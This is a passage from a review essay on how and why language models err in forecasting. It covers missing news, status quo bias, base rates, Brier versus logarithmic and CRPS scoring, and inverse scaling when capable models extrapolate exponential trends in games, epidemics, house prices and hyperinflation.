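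News clearly helps, but a good deal of error remains. That error is weak evidence against the view, since nobody can predict everything from the news. We need some idea of how well a sound forecaster would have done with the same information.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, used questions about scientific advances to try to separate errors due to missing knowledge from errors due to poor forecasting. They defined the "knowledge gap" as the improvement from letting a model search for information from before its cutoff, and the "forecasting gap" as the further improvement from letting it search without restriction. When GPT-5.4 predicted the dates of advances after its cutoff, on a scale where the exact month scores 1, the knowledge gap was 0.07 and the forecasting gap was 0.44. Wu and colleagues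 conclude that missing knowledge can't fully explain the errors. But an unrestricted search can find the publication that announced the advance, so the forecasting gap includes the whole difference between predicting a date and looking it up. Even an excellent forecaster would have a large forecasting gap.

Their comparison with people is more useful. They gave people and GPT-4o the same packets of evidence about 100 advances in AI. On yes-or-no questions, people were right 73.0% of the time and GPT-4o 52.5%, so GPT-4o evidently lacked something besides news. But the people answered after many of the events had happened, and telling them to skip anything they recognised may not have removed all their hindsight. GPT-4o is also far behind current models.

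The view also assumes that what a model remembers from before its cutoff is correct. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026), in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, found reason to doubt this in Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each market that a model had to forecast, they checked what it remembered about the ten most similar past markets. Compared with cases where the model recalled the outcome but got some details wrong, its squared error was about 0.20 higher on average when it misremembered all ten outcomes, and only about 0.07 higher when it remembered none. This is a correlation, and thin training data on a subject could cause both the false memories and the bad forecasts. But if the false memories themselves make the forecasts worse, recent news will have to correct mistakes as well as fill gaps.

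### Why accuracy still fell in Daily Oracle

The main objection to the missing-news view is that models in Daily Oracle did worse on later questions even when they had news. Dai and colleagues gave them five articles per question, all published before the answer. This made some models considerably more accurate, but accuracy still declined over time. The researchers then supplied the article that the question came from, so the models only had to understand the text rather than forecast. Accuracy approached 90%, yet most models still did worse on later questions. Dai and colleagues attribute this to outdated representations inside the model, meaning roughly that a model trained on old text is worse at understanding new text.

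Poor retrieval can't explain the whole decline, because some of it remained when models had the article with the answer in it. The retrieval may still have been poor. The researchers used BM25, which ranks articles by the words they share with the question, and kept at most 512 words of each article. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse with these articles than without them.

A better reply is that the models were old. Five of the eight had about eight billion parameters or fewer, or came from the GPT-3.5 generation, and the gains in *WorldReasoner* suggest that newer models make good use of articles. But that study's main results pool all the questions, so they don't show whether accuracy with search still falls over time.

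The questions may also have become harder, which could explain the decline under every condition. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 for all the models, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ran to April 2024. Dai and colleagues suggest that training collections contain too much text from before September 2021. Harder questions would produce the same pattern, and Daily Oracle has no human scores to show whether difficulty changed. The mix of topics stayed fairly stable, which is some evidence that the questions did not become harder.

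Results from Thomas and colleagues show how much the choice of questions can matter. Two versions of GPT-5.6 did better on later questions in a set based on news from 2007 to 2020, but worse on later papers in a test of predicting scientific citations. The news questions all predate the end of the models' training data, so missing news can't explain the improvement on them.

The Daily Oracle results show that supplying articles didn't fully fix some older models, but they don't show that those models assumed nothing would change. The models could have misread the new articles, which is a different fault.

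### Telling missing news from an assumption of no change

None of the scores above can separate these two faults, because accuracy and the Brier score treat a missed coup and a false alarm alike. A decomposition that Li, Li and Cong use, from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, is more informative:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and calibrated ones, so lower is better despite the name. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals b(1 − b), where b is the fraction of events that happen.

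Suppose that 20% of the situations in a set of questions will change, so that uncertainty is 0.16. Three forecasters might do as follows:

| Forecaster | Probabilities given | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no news but is otherwise sound | 20% for every question | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Assumes little will change | 5% for every question | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.1825 |
| Has the news and uses it well | 5% for one half, 35% for the other, both correct | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1375 |

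Missing news lowers resolution, because the forecaster can't tell which situations are about to change. Assuming that nothing will change worsens reliability, because changes happen more often than the forecasts imply. To detect this bias, researchers need to record whether "yes" means a change on each question, which a mixed set of news questions doesn't show.

Forecasts of quantities offer a similar test. If a price moves up or down at random each month, its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of the number of months. A model whose data ended 15 months ago has to allow for 16 months of movement when it forecasts next month's price. Its range should be four times as wide as a forecast made with today's price, and should narrow when the model is given that price. A narrow range around the old price would suggest that the model is forecasting as if little has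 changed.

The direction of the errors can also mislead if researchers choose the questions by their outcomes. Wu and colleagues found that all six of their models dated scientific advances too late, GPT-5.4 by a median of 6.5 months. But their collection contains only advances that had appeared by March 2026, so it leaves out any that a model predicted for 2025 and that hadn't happened by then. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too slow on this collection, so the late dates don't necessarily mean that the models expect slow change. On the yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 leaned towards answering that an advance would happen.

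A fair test would give a model the date, the current figures and the latest news, then compare the probabilities it gives for changes with how often those changes happen. If the model still underestimated change, missing news couldn't explain that status quo bias.

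## The view that expecting little change is usually right

Suppose someone gives a model today's date and this week's news, then asks whether a prime minister will resign by the end of the month, and the model answers 3%. Many good human forecasters would answer much the same, even though the answer could look like a sign that the model treats the world as frozen at its training cutoff. These forecasters start from the status quo, the outcome if nothing happens, and move away from it only as far as specific evidence justifies. On the third view, models that forecast little change are doing the same thing, and they are usually right.

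The argument starts from how people write questions. They ask about things that would be news, such as resignations, invasions and mergers. Most of these require several steps to happen before the deadline, and a delay in any of them makes the answer No.

### How often the answer is No

In early 2026 Metaculus ran a tournament of 297 scored questions for AI forecasting systems. A little over half were yes-or-no questions, and 67% of those resolved No. On the site's main feed, about 70% resolve No.

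Metaculus also entered 65 systems of its own, which combined a shared prompt with different models and search tools. The prompt includes instructions to write down the time left and the status quo outcome, and to remember that "the world changes slowly most of the time". The best of these systems, built on GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Metaculus reports no comparison that isolates the reminder, so we can't tell whether it helped. But when one of these systems gives a low probability, the reason may be the prompt rather than the model's own assumptions about the world.

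The share of No answers depends heavily on the kind of question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated how often different types resolved Yes in ForecastBench, a public test that keeps generating new questions from prediction markets and public datasets:

| Type of question | Resolved Yes |
|---|---|
| Tenfold spike in recorded conflict | 0% |
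| Any increase in recorded conflict | 23% |
| Chess player's rating at least 1% higher | 1% |
| Economic statistic higher than now | 42% |
| Share price higher than now | 58% |
| Swimming world record | 99% |

The answer "No" doesn't always mean no change. The swimming questions presumably ask whether somebody will still hold a record, so for those "Yes" means no change. For questions about whether a share price will be higher or lower, neither answer means no change. Today's price is a good forecast of next week's, but it doesn't help predict the direction of the move, and every system Murphy compared was at chance on those questions. One Metaculus question asked whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. It resolved Yes, which was a change only if the designation wasn't already in force when the question opened. Anyone who wants to use the 67% as evidence about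 change would have to sort the questions by whether each outcome was a change.

### How well simple baselines do

Even if every No meant no change, it wouldn't follow that a forecaster should always answer No. A forecaster who gives every question 0% gets a Brier score equal to the share that resolve Yes, which is 0.33 at Metaculus's rate of 33%. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, and answering 33% to everything scores about 0.22. Lower scores are better, so a forecaster who always answers No does worse than one who always answers 50%, despite being right two times in three.

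In the study by Li, Li and Cong, the constant forecast scored 0.216 on later Polymarket questions, which implies that about 32% of them resolved Yes. (A rate of 68% would give the same score, but would be odd for a betting site.) Ruling out every event would have scored 0.32. The four Claude models did far better than that, so they can't have been treating every event as close to impossible.

On some types of question, though, ruling out change is very hard to beat. Murphy calls a forecast of 0% "nearly optimal" for the tenfold conflict spikes and for a set of questions about vaccines. Murphy also tested a more general baseline, base-rate persistence, which uses no language model and gives each ForecastBench dataset question the past frequency for its type. It scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, which converts the average Brier score to a scale where higher is better and constant answers of 50%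 get 50. GPT-5, without search, scored 60.1, and Murphy's own system, which searches the web and averages five attempts, scored 62.4. The equivalent Brier scores are about 0.17, 0.16 and 0.14. The models improve on the baseline, but past frequencies alone account for most of their gain over 50.

A market price offers another kind of no-change baseline. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the price from ten days before forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated the score for submitting that old price unchanged, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no better. This is a strong result, but half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders considered them nearly settled. A price also already includes traders' views of what might change, so copying it assumes that the odds will stay the same, which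 is much safer than assuming that the world will.

### Why the deadline matters

The case for expecting little change is strongest for short deadlines. Suppose the chance of a change is the same every year, and call it h. The chance of getting through one year without a change is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one change within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

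For two values of h, this gives:

| Deadline | h = 2% | h = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| 1 year | 2% | 10% |
| 5 years | 10% | 41% |
| 10 years | 18% | 65% |
| 25 years | 40% | 93% |

With a 10% yearly chance, No is almost always the right answer for next month and usually the wrong one for the next ten years. A high share of No answers in a set of short questions is therefore compatible with a world that changes a great deal. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers are mostly those with the shortest horizons. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the limits of a test that AI systems do well on.)

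In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for short-term forecasts but may be a bad one for long-term forecasts. People who learned the rule from quick feedback may not remember where they got it, and so may not notice when it stops applying. A model could make the same mistake if its developers reward it for accuracy on questions that resolve within weeks.

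A sound forecaster's probabilities should therefore rise as the deadline gets later, though not always along this exact curve. A government is more likely to fall in an election year, so h isn't constant. Uncertainty about h also flattens the curve. Suppose a forecaster thinks a regime is equally likely to be completely stable or to have a 20% chance of falling each year. The chance that it falls in the first year is 10%, but the chance over ten years is 45%, not the 65% that a constant 10% a year would give, because the regime may be completely stable. So a model isn't necessarily biased if its probabilities rise more slowly than the formula's.

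Some forecasts of little change are still hard to defend. If a model gives an event a 2% chance within one year and a 4% chance within ten, it implies that the event is, on average, about one-ninth as likely in each of the last nine years as in the first. That could make sense if the risk comes from a crisis that will soon pass. If the model forecast this way in general, it would be status quo bias, and a test with only one-year questions would not detect it.

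*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) comes closest to checking directly whether models pass this test. It has models forecast quantities that can only move one way. For example, the number of people who have climbed Mount Everest can't fall between one year and a later one, and the men's 100-metre record can't get slower. This check catches forecasts that move in the wrong direction, but a model could pass the check while predicting far too little change.

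Newer models still have trouble with the related task of adjusting probabilities as evidence changes. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scenarios in which the evidence for an outcome got steadily stronger or weaker. Depending on the model, the probabilities moved the wrong way in 27% to 47% of the checks. Models may handle a later deadline better because it is simpler than new evidence, but this result is a reason not to assume they do.

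The prompts in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) stated today's date, the deadline and the number of days between them. Any tester can do the same, so models shouldn't lose track of how much time is left. ForecastBench already asks some questions with up to eight resolution dates, so researchers could compare how fast forecasts rise at later dates with how fast outcomes do. None of the studies cited here makes that comparison, which leaves a large gap in the evidence for the third view. That view requires models to expect little change soon and more change later, and so far only the first part has much support.

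### How a forecaster can profit from ignoring rare events

Sempere's more basic objection is that predicting no change "might do well, until it doesn't". His example is a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. The first one arrives after 50 years on average, and until then people who forecast 2% have a worse record than people who forecast roughly 0%.

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster for treating a small chance as zero. If the true yearly chance of an event is 2%, a forecaster who says 2% has an expected score of 0.02 × 0.98² + 0.98 × 0.02² = 0.0196, and one who says 0% has an expected score of 0.0200. The 2% forecaster does better by only 0.0004 a year. The chance that a decade passes without the event is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and in that case the 0% forecaster has a perfect score. It takes 35 years before the event is more likely than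 not to have happened.

Once the catastrophe happens, the ranking usually reverses. If it happens in year 50, the 2% forecaster's squared errors add up to 0.98 and the 0% forecaster's to 1.00. Forecasting a small probability p beats forecasting zero whenever the event happens in more than p/2 of the cases, which here means more than once in a hundred years. Sempere's point is about the years before the catastrophe, when people have to decide whom to believe.

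Asking more questions makes it much easier to distinguish a forecaster who gives accurate small probabilities from one who always says 0%. With 500 independent questions, each with a true chance of 2%, a forecaster who says 0% scores better than one who says 2% only about 3% of the time. Testers can't find that many independent questions about rare catastrophes, but they can use questions about smaller changes to check how a model forecasts those.

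Even then, a single average may hide a forecaster's skill at predicting rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly, but knows nothing about the coin flips, gets an average Brier score of about 0.125, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives every rare event a 5% chance, but cuts the error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, scores about 0.10. Developers who choose models by average Brier score will tend to choose the second one.

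Paleka and colleagues recommend also reporting the logarithmic score, which is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is again better. In Sempere's example, the 2% forecaster scores 0.02 in each quiet year and 3.9 in the year of the catastrophe. The 0% forecaster scores 0 in each quiet year and infinity in the year of the catastrophe, so their average stays infinite however good their later forecasts are. A forecaster who says 0.1% avoids an infinite score, but if the true probability is 2%, their expected score is 0.139, about 40% worse than the 0.098 expected for the 2% forecaster. The expected Brier scores of these two forecasters differ by less than 2%.

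But no scoring rule can penalise a forecaster for missing an event that hasn't happened yet. In the 82% of decades that pass without a catastrophe, the forecaster who said 0% gets a perfect logarithmic score too. That record doesn't show whether a forecaster understood the risk and got lucky or never considered it.

### Expecting No and expecting good news

A low probability can also come from the way a model reacts to a question's wording. Cho and Koshiyama set out to measure whether models favour good outcomes. They wrote 60 scenarios and asked each of 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. They then calculated

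skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

and called a positive result optimistic. Fourteen models came out positive, including GPT-5.4 at +10.0. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out negative, at −5.1 and −7.7.

The label doesn't fit the formula very well. The skew is the sum of the two answers minus 100. A model that gives a startup an optimistic 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure has a skew of zero. One that answers 70% and 15% has a skew of −15, which would count as pessimism. The skew measures whether a model gives too much or too little probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown fits this reading, since GPT-5.4-mini's average answers were above 50% for both good and bad outcomes, and Sonnet 4.6's were below 50% for both.

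On this reading, the results are more relevant to the third view than the paper's title suggests. When asked whether something will happen, Sonnet 4.6 leans towards No and GPT-5.4 towards Yes, before accounting for how often such things happen. Neither is a lean for or against change, because the scenarios don't distinguish outcomes that would alter the status quo from outcomes that would preserve it. The leans also disappeared when the scenario stated a base rate, which all the models simply repeated. They should therefore matter most for one-off events with no obvious past frequency, which are the events people most want a forecaster to judge.

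### What a No can reveal

The 3% forecast for the prime minister's resignation has several possible explanations. It may reflect how rarely prime ministers resign in a given month, a tendency to lean towards No on every question, a prompt that told the model to favour the status quo, or an assumption that the world hasn't changed since the training cutoff. If the prime minister stays, the forecast gets the same score whichever explanation is right.

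Changing the question can help distinguish some of these explanations. A model that leans towards answering No will also give too low a probability that the prime minister will still be in office at the end of the month, so its probabilities of the prime minister leaving and staying will add up to less than 100%. A model that expects the present situation to last more or less for ever will barely raise its probability of a resignation when the deadline moves from one month to three years. A model that uses base rates properly will pass both checks, and over many such questions, changes will occur about as often as it forecasts.

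Passing them would not show what the model does when the base rate changes. Dubrawski, in a comment on an effective altruism forum, quotes a rough count by Metaculus's Anthony Aguirre from the COVID-19 pandemic. Historically, about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had resolved Yes, but over a little more than four months the figure was 54%. Some of the increase may reflect a change in what people were asking. A forecaster who had learned the old rate and answered 30% to every question would have gone from a Brier score of 0.21 to about 0.31, which is worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

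## The view that models extend recent patterns too far

Suppose a city's house price index has risen by about 15% a year for five years, doubling to 100. The boom then ends, and three years later the index is at 80. A forecaster who expected no change would have predicted 100, and one who expected the boom to continue would have predicted 152. Both assumed that something would last, but the first expected too little change and the second expected far too much.

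On the fourth view, the usual error in language models' forecasts is to extend a pattern in recent data too far. The pattern may be a level or a rate of growth, so the forecasts can err in either direction, and a test for status quo bias alone will miss many of the errors.

Most of the evidence comes from Merrill and colleagues, who gave models the current figures and found that the more capable models often scored worse on long-range forecasts. Researchers call this inverse scaling because models usually improve at a task as they get larger and better trained.

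### Forecasting a strategy game

The first results came from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilizations build cities, raise money, develop technologies and fight wars. The researchers generated every game themselves using computer players, so no model could have seen the outcomes in its training data.

In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) stop each game at turn 60 and give the model a report of about 300 lines, with figures for each civilization at five-turn intervals and a list of events. The model then forecasts the state of the game at seven later points, 30 turns apart, from turn 90 to turn 270.

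A forecaster could easily extend the growth in one of these reports too far. The treasury of a civilization called Komi rises from 166 gold at turn 45 to 261 at turn 60. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would hold about 147,000 gold by turn 270. For comparison, Lee and colleagues use 2,000 gold as the full range of treasury values when they standardise their scores.

For each quantity, the model gives its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 800 gold means the model assigns a 90% chance to the treasury holding 800 or less. The researchers turn these percentiles into a full probability distribution and score it with the CRPS, where lower is better.

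Merrill and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard AI tests. Their 28 models scored from 114 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 155 (Claude Opus 4.6). They ranked the models by capability and by average CRPS, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that a more capable model always forecast better, and −1 that it always forecast worse.

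The correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon, 30 turns ahead, and −0.42 at the longest, 210 turns ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is −0.72 to −0.02, which barely excludes zero. But the reversal doesn't seem to come from differences between companies, since the correlation was −0.68 when the researchers kept only the most capable model from each of 16 release families.

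Misreading the reports can't explain it either. When Lee and colleagues asked nine of the models about facts already in the turn-60 reports, the models made almost no mistakes.

The result depended on the quantity. At the longest horizon, the correlation was negative for treasury (−0.46), territory (−0.36), population (−0.12) and number of cities (−0.10). It was positive for number of technologies (+0.22) and overall score (+0.12), neither of which can decline for long. Treasuries are especially unstable, and fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the games. Treasury was also the only single quantity with a statistically significant correlation. The correlation for the other three quantities that can decline was −0.26, which could easily be due to chance.

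### What happens when exponential growth stops

To find out which part of the forecast was responsible, Merrill and colleagues scored each percentile separately with the pinball loss. For a 90th percentile q and an outcome y, the loss is

0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q

0.1 × (q − y) if y is below q

At the longest horizon, more capable models did worse on the 90th percentile (a correlation of −0.57 for the four quantities that can decline), but capability made little difference to the 10th. According to the researchers, more capable models are better at recognising accelerating growth and raise their upper estimates to follow it, so those estimates are far above the outcome when the growth stops. Their lower estimates don't move, and so still allow for a fall.

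The researchers then tried to reproduce the failure with simulated epidemics, in which

new infections on day t = β × S(t) × I(t) / N

S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, I is the number currently infected, N is the population and β is the transmission rate. Early on, nearly everyone can catch the disease, so cases grow exponentially. Growth slows as S shrinks. At some point between day 70 and day 149, a public-health intervention also cuts β by 30% to 70%. The models received the first 60 days as an unlabeled list of numbers and forecast up to 210 days further. Across 27 models, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62.

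For comparison, the researchers made series that grew in a straight line before a similar drop. More capable models did better on these, with a correlation of +0.61. An appendix describes this result as null, but either way there was no inverse scaling. The correlation was also positive, at +0.70, when the drop was permanent. A crash alone therefore doesn't produce inverse scaling.

When a trend ends, the size of a forecaster's error depends heavily on the shape of growth they assumed. Suppose a series stands at 100 and will have fallen to 50 after 210 days. A forecaster who adds 10 a day predicts 2,200 and misses by 2,150. One who adds 10% a day predicts about 49 billion. If the true growth has been exponential, the second forecaster understood the data better but will do far worse when the growth ends. A weak model that mistakes exponential growth for linear growth can therefore make a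 smaller error than a model that identifies it correctly.

In many of these epidemics, growth probably ended without a structural break. With parameters from the middle of the researchers' ranges, cases peak about a week after the end of the data given to the models, before the earliest possible intervention, because the disease is running out of people to infect. Someone who knew that the numbers came from an epidemic could have expected this peak, but a model given only the numbers had much less basis for predicting it.

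### Scale and post-training in Llama

Models that differ in capability also differ in many other ways, including size and post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. To separate the effects of these two, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. They used a base model and a post-trained "instruct" model at each of two sizes, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All four continued the same 100 simulated epidemics and 100 straight-line series, this time without a crash in the straight lines.

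These were the CRPS results 210 days ahead. The trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of scores.

| Model | Epidemics, median | Epidemics, trimmed mean | Straight lines, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B base | 190 | 3,100 | 6.0 |
| 70B instruct | 230 | 1.1 million | 7.3 |
| 405B base | 680 | 67,000 | 5.8 |
| 405B instruct | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 |

Greater model size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they made them much worse. In the smaller model, post-training hardly changed the typical forecast but made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of the epidemics. In the larger model, it did so in 63% of them and also made the typical forecast worse. No simulated population had more than a million people, so the largest errors came from forecasts of more cases than there were people. These effects had not yet appeared in forecasts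 16 days ahead.

The models in the experiment received a string of numbers to continue, with no instructions or request for a forecast. Base models do this naturally, but developers train instruct models to answer requests, so some of the difference between the two may come from using instruct models for something they weren't designed to do. Post-training also combines several kinds of training, and the experiment can't show which one is responsible.

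### Outbreaks, house prices and hyperinflation

Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in four sets of real data, again presented as unlabelled numbers:

| Series | Forecast horizon | Correlation between capability and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US metropolitan areas, from December 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |
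| Measles cases in 1,339 state seasons | 20 weeks | −0.41 |

The researchers chose the first three sets because they knew the growth trends had broken. Anyone who continues a trend will score badly on such sets, even if continuing trends is usually sensible. These results show that the failure can occur in real data, but not how often a user would run into it.

The measles data are a better test, because the researchers included every season from 1928 to 1962 that met basic standards of data quality. Each series gave 12 weeks of cases, starting from the late-summer low. The correlation was +0.64 two weeks ahead, around zero by eight weeks, and −0.42 at 16 weeks. But without the three models from the French company Mistral, which forecast measles unusually well for their capability, the 16-week correlation weakens to about −0.20, which is not statistically significant.

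Influenza showed no inverse scaling. The correlation was +0.14 for modern American data and +0.22 for explosive epidemics between 1919 and 1951, and neither differed significantly from zero. The researchers had specified in advance that the effect should require faster-than-linear growth and a risk that the trend will break, and they argue that influenza doesn't grow explosively enough. The results fit their account, but the historical comparison had only seven models, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

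Another limitation is that the researchers set reasoning to its lowest level in the epidemic simulation and the tests on real data. Reasoning might have prevented forecasts of more cases than there are people, but the available checks suggest it wouldn't have helped much. In the game, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56 among the 11 models that used reasoning, although with so few models this could be chance. The researchers also repeated part of the measles test with reasoning on for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 improved noticeably at 8 and 12 weeks, but all three models' scores hardly changed at 16 and 20 weeks.

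### Usually too low, occasionally far too high

Despite these results, capable models usually forecast too little growth for measles. If a model's forecasts are well calibrated, 10% of outcomes should exceed its 90th percentiles and half should exceed its medians. In the 16-week measles forecasts, 79% of outcomes exceeded the 90th percentiles on average, and 90% exceeded the medians.

The more capable models set higher 90th percentiles, which brought the share of outcomes above them closer to 10%. Their scores were still worse, which can happen because pinball loss grows with the size of each error. Suppose a model's 90th percentile is 100 cases too low in nine outbreaks and 10 million too high in a tenth. The first nine errors add 9 × 0.9 × 100 = 810 to the total loss, and the tenth adds 0.1 × 10 million = 1 million, so the average depends almost entirely on the one absurd forecast.

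Something similar seems to have happened in the measles data. The Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini and a reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged more than 100,000. One forecast with a CRPS of 134 million is enough to raise the average over 1,339 series to 100,000. Merrill and colleagues attribute the worse scores to the many ordinary seasons in which cases stayed well below the raised upper estimates, but their figures on how often outcomes exceeded those estimates suggest that the cause was a smaller number of forecasts that were far too high.

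In the game, the models expected too much growth for some civilizations and too little for others. Lee and colleagues report that at the longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the models' 10th percentiles. The models therefore badly underestimated the risk of a collapse. But across the four quantities that can decline, 39% of outcomes were above the 90th percentile.

The evidence therefore supports only a narrower version of this view. When growth looks exponential, more capable models seem more likely to make an occasional forecast that is wildly too high, even though most of their forecasts are too low. A user could catch the worst overestimates by checking forecasts against an obvious limit, such as the state's population.

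### Why the Brier score hid the failure

More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, with a correlation of +0.45. To check whether question type explained the difference, Merrill and colleagues converted the percentile forecasts into yes-or-no forecasts. For each quantity that can decline, they calculated each model's implied probability that the outcome would be above the median across the 55 game worlds. The correlation with capability was +0.50 when these converted forecasts were scored by Brier score, and −0.51 when the original percentile forecasts were scored by CRPS.

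The reason is that the Brier score takes no account of how far a forecast overshoots the threshold, while the CRPS does.

For the measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the researchers computed Brier scores for thresholds at every tenth percentile of the actual outcomes, from the 10th to the 90th. The more capable models scored better at all nine. Their worse CRPS must therefore come mostly from thresholds outside that range, above all from case counts far higher than almost any season reached. People don't write forecasting questions about such implausibly high counts, so a public tournament made up of yes-or-no questions would be unlikely to reveal this failure.

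The right score depends on what the forecast is for. A hospital deciding whether to open an extra ward needs the probability that cases will exceed its capacity, and the more capable model would probably serve it better. But one absurd estimate could ruin an agency that orders medicine in proportion to the average forecast. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score that covers the extremes alongside the usual Brier score.

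A Brier score can be better than another and still be poor. In the nine-model comparison by Lee and colleagues, the average score on the game's yes-or-no questions was 0.264 at the longest horizon, slightly worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time.

### When it helps to name the series

People rarely ask for forecasts of anonymous numbers, so Merrill and colleagues also tested models that were told what they were forecasting. A general warning that "the current trend may or may not continue" weakened the effect for house prices, but it made little difference for hyperinflation and didn't help with COVID-19.

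Naming the series often made a bigger difference. When the prompt gave the country and the start date, the correlation for COVID-19 rose from −0.49 to +0.39. Naming the city and the index eliminated the inverse scaling for house prices. Labels also weakened it for measles and the simulated epidemics, but not for hyperinflation.

The COVID-19 and housing results may partly reflect memory. A model told that it is looking at American house prices in December 2005 can draw on training data about the crash that followed, without having to forecast it. The measles result is harder to explain that way, because the researchers added only one sentence, stating that the series showed the course of a communicable disease, without naming the disease, place or year. With that sentence, the correlation at 20 weeks went from −0.50 to −0.08. Information about the kind of process that produced the numbers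 seems to have helped the capable models limit their forecasts.

The hyperinflation result is the most troubling, because the models could recall the relevant history. The researchers asked four models what was happening to the economy during each of the 12 episodes, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. While forecasting Brazilian prices from data for 1985 to 1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them. Its forecast still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high. A very high 90th percentile would be reasonable, since nobody knows when a hyperinflation will end, but a median that high means the model put the chance of even higher prices at 50%.

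Claude Opus 4.6 considered the possibility of a break but gave it almost no weight in its numerical forecasts. This is evidence against the view that models only lack information.

### A newer test with the opposite result

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also used Freeciv in *CivWorldBench* and found that more capable models forecast quantities better. They tested 11 models with reasoning on, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model saw reports from three turns and forecast 60 to 300 turns ahead. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.84 in the main setting, +0.92 in games with unfamiliar rules and maps, and +0.67 when the models saw only what one civilization could see.

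Newer models and reasoning may explain part of the difference, but the scoring may too. Li and colleagues scored treasury and population on a logarithmic scale, which measures how many times too high or too low a forecast is. If a treasury holds 500 gold, a forecast of 147,000 is 146,500 too high on an ordinary scale. On the logarithmic scale, it counts about the same as a forecast that is 293 times too low. Li and colleagues also limited how much a very bad result in one game could lower a model's average. Both choices are reasonable, but they reduce the weight of the rare, enormous overshoots that seem to account for the results of Merrill and colleagues. Somebody would have to score the same forecasts both ways to find out whether newer models have stopped making these errors.

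*CivWorldBench* also tests the fourth view more directly, by comparing each model with a forecaster who simply continues the recent trend:

score = 1 − (model's error / trend forecaster's error)

A score of 0 means a model did no better than the trend forecaster, and 1 is a perfect score. In the main setting, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.33, or roughly a third less error than the trend forecaster, and the best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.37. These models must be doing more than extending the latest trend. But continuing a trend for 300 turns works poorly in a game full of wars, so the trend forecaster isn't hard to beat.

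The models did much worse when the researchers changed something in the game, such as a civilization's treasury, and asked what would follow. Nine of the 11 scored well below a forecaster who assumed the change would have no effect. They usually got the direction of the effect right but misjudged its size, often overestimating it. Li and colleagues conclude that current models are "competent trend extrapolators but weak causal simulators".

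### Expecting a deviation to last

A forecaster can also carry a pattern too far by expecting something temporary to last. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested this with an experiment that economists had first run on people. It uses series that follow the rule

xₜ = μ + ρxₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here xₜ is the value at time t, εₜ is a random shock, and ρ is the share of the last value that carries over. The researchers set μ to zero, so the series tends to return to an average of zero whenever ρ is below 1.

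Suppose ρ is 0.2 and the latest value is 10. The best forecast of the next value is 0.2 × 10 = 2, but a forecaster who thinks ρ is 0.6 will predict 6. Five steps ahead, the best forecast is 10 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.003, while this forecaster will predict about 0.8.

This is a mild form of level persistence, because the forecaster expects too little movement back towards the average, while someone who expected no change would say 10. By contrast, a model that continues exponential growth after the growth has ended shows trend persistence and expects too much change. The two papers therefore show different errors, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

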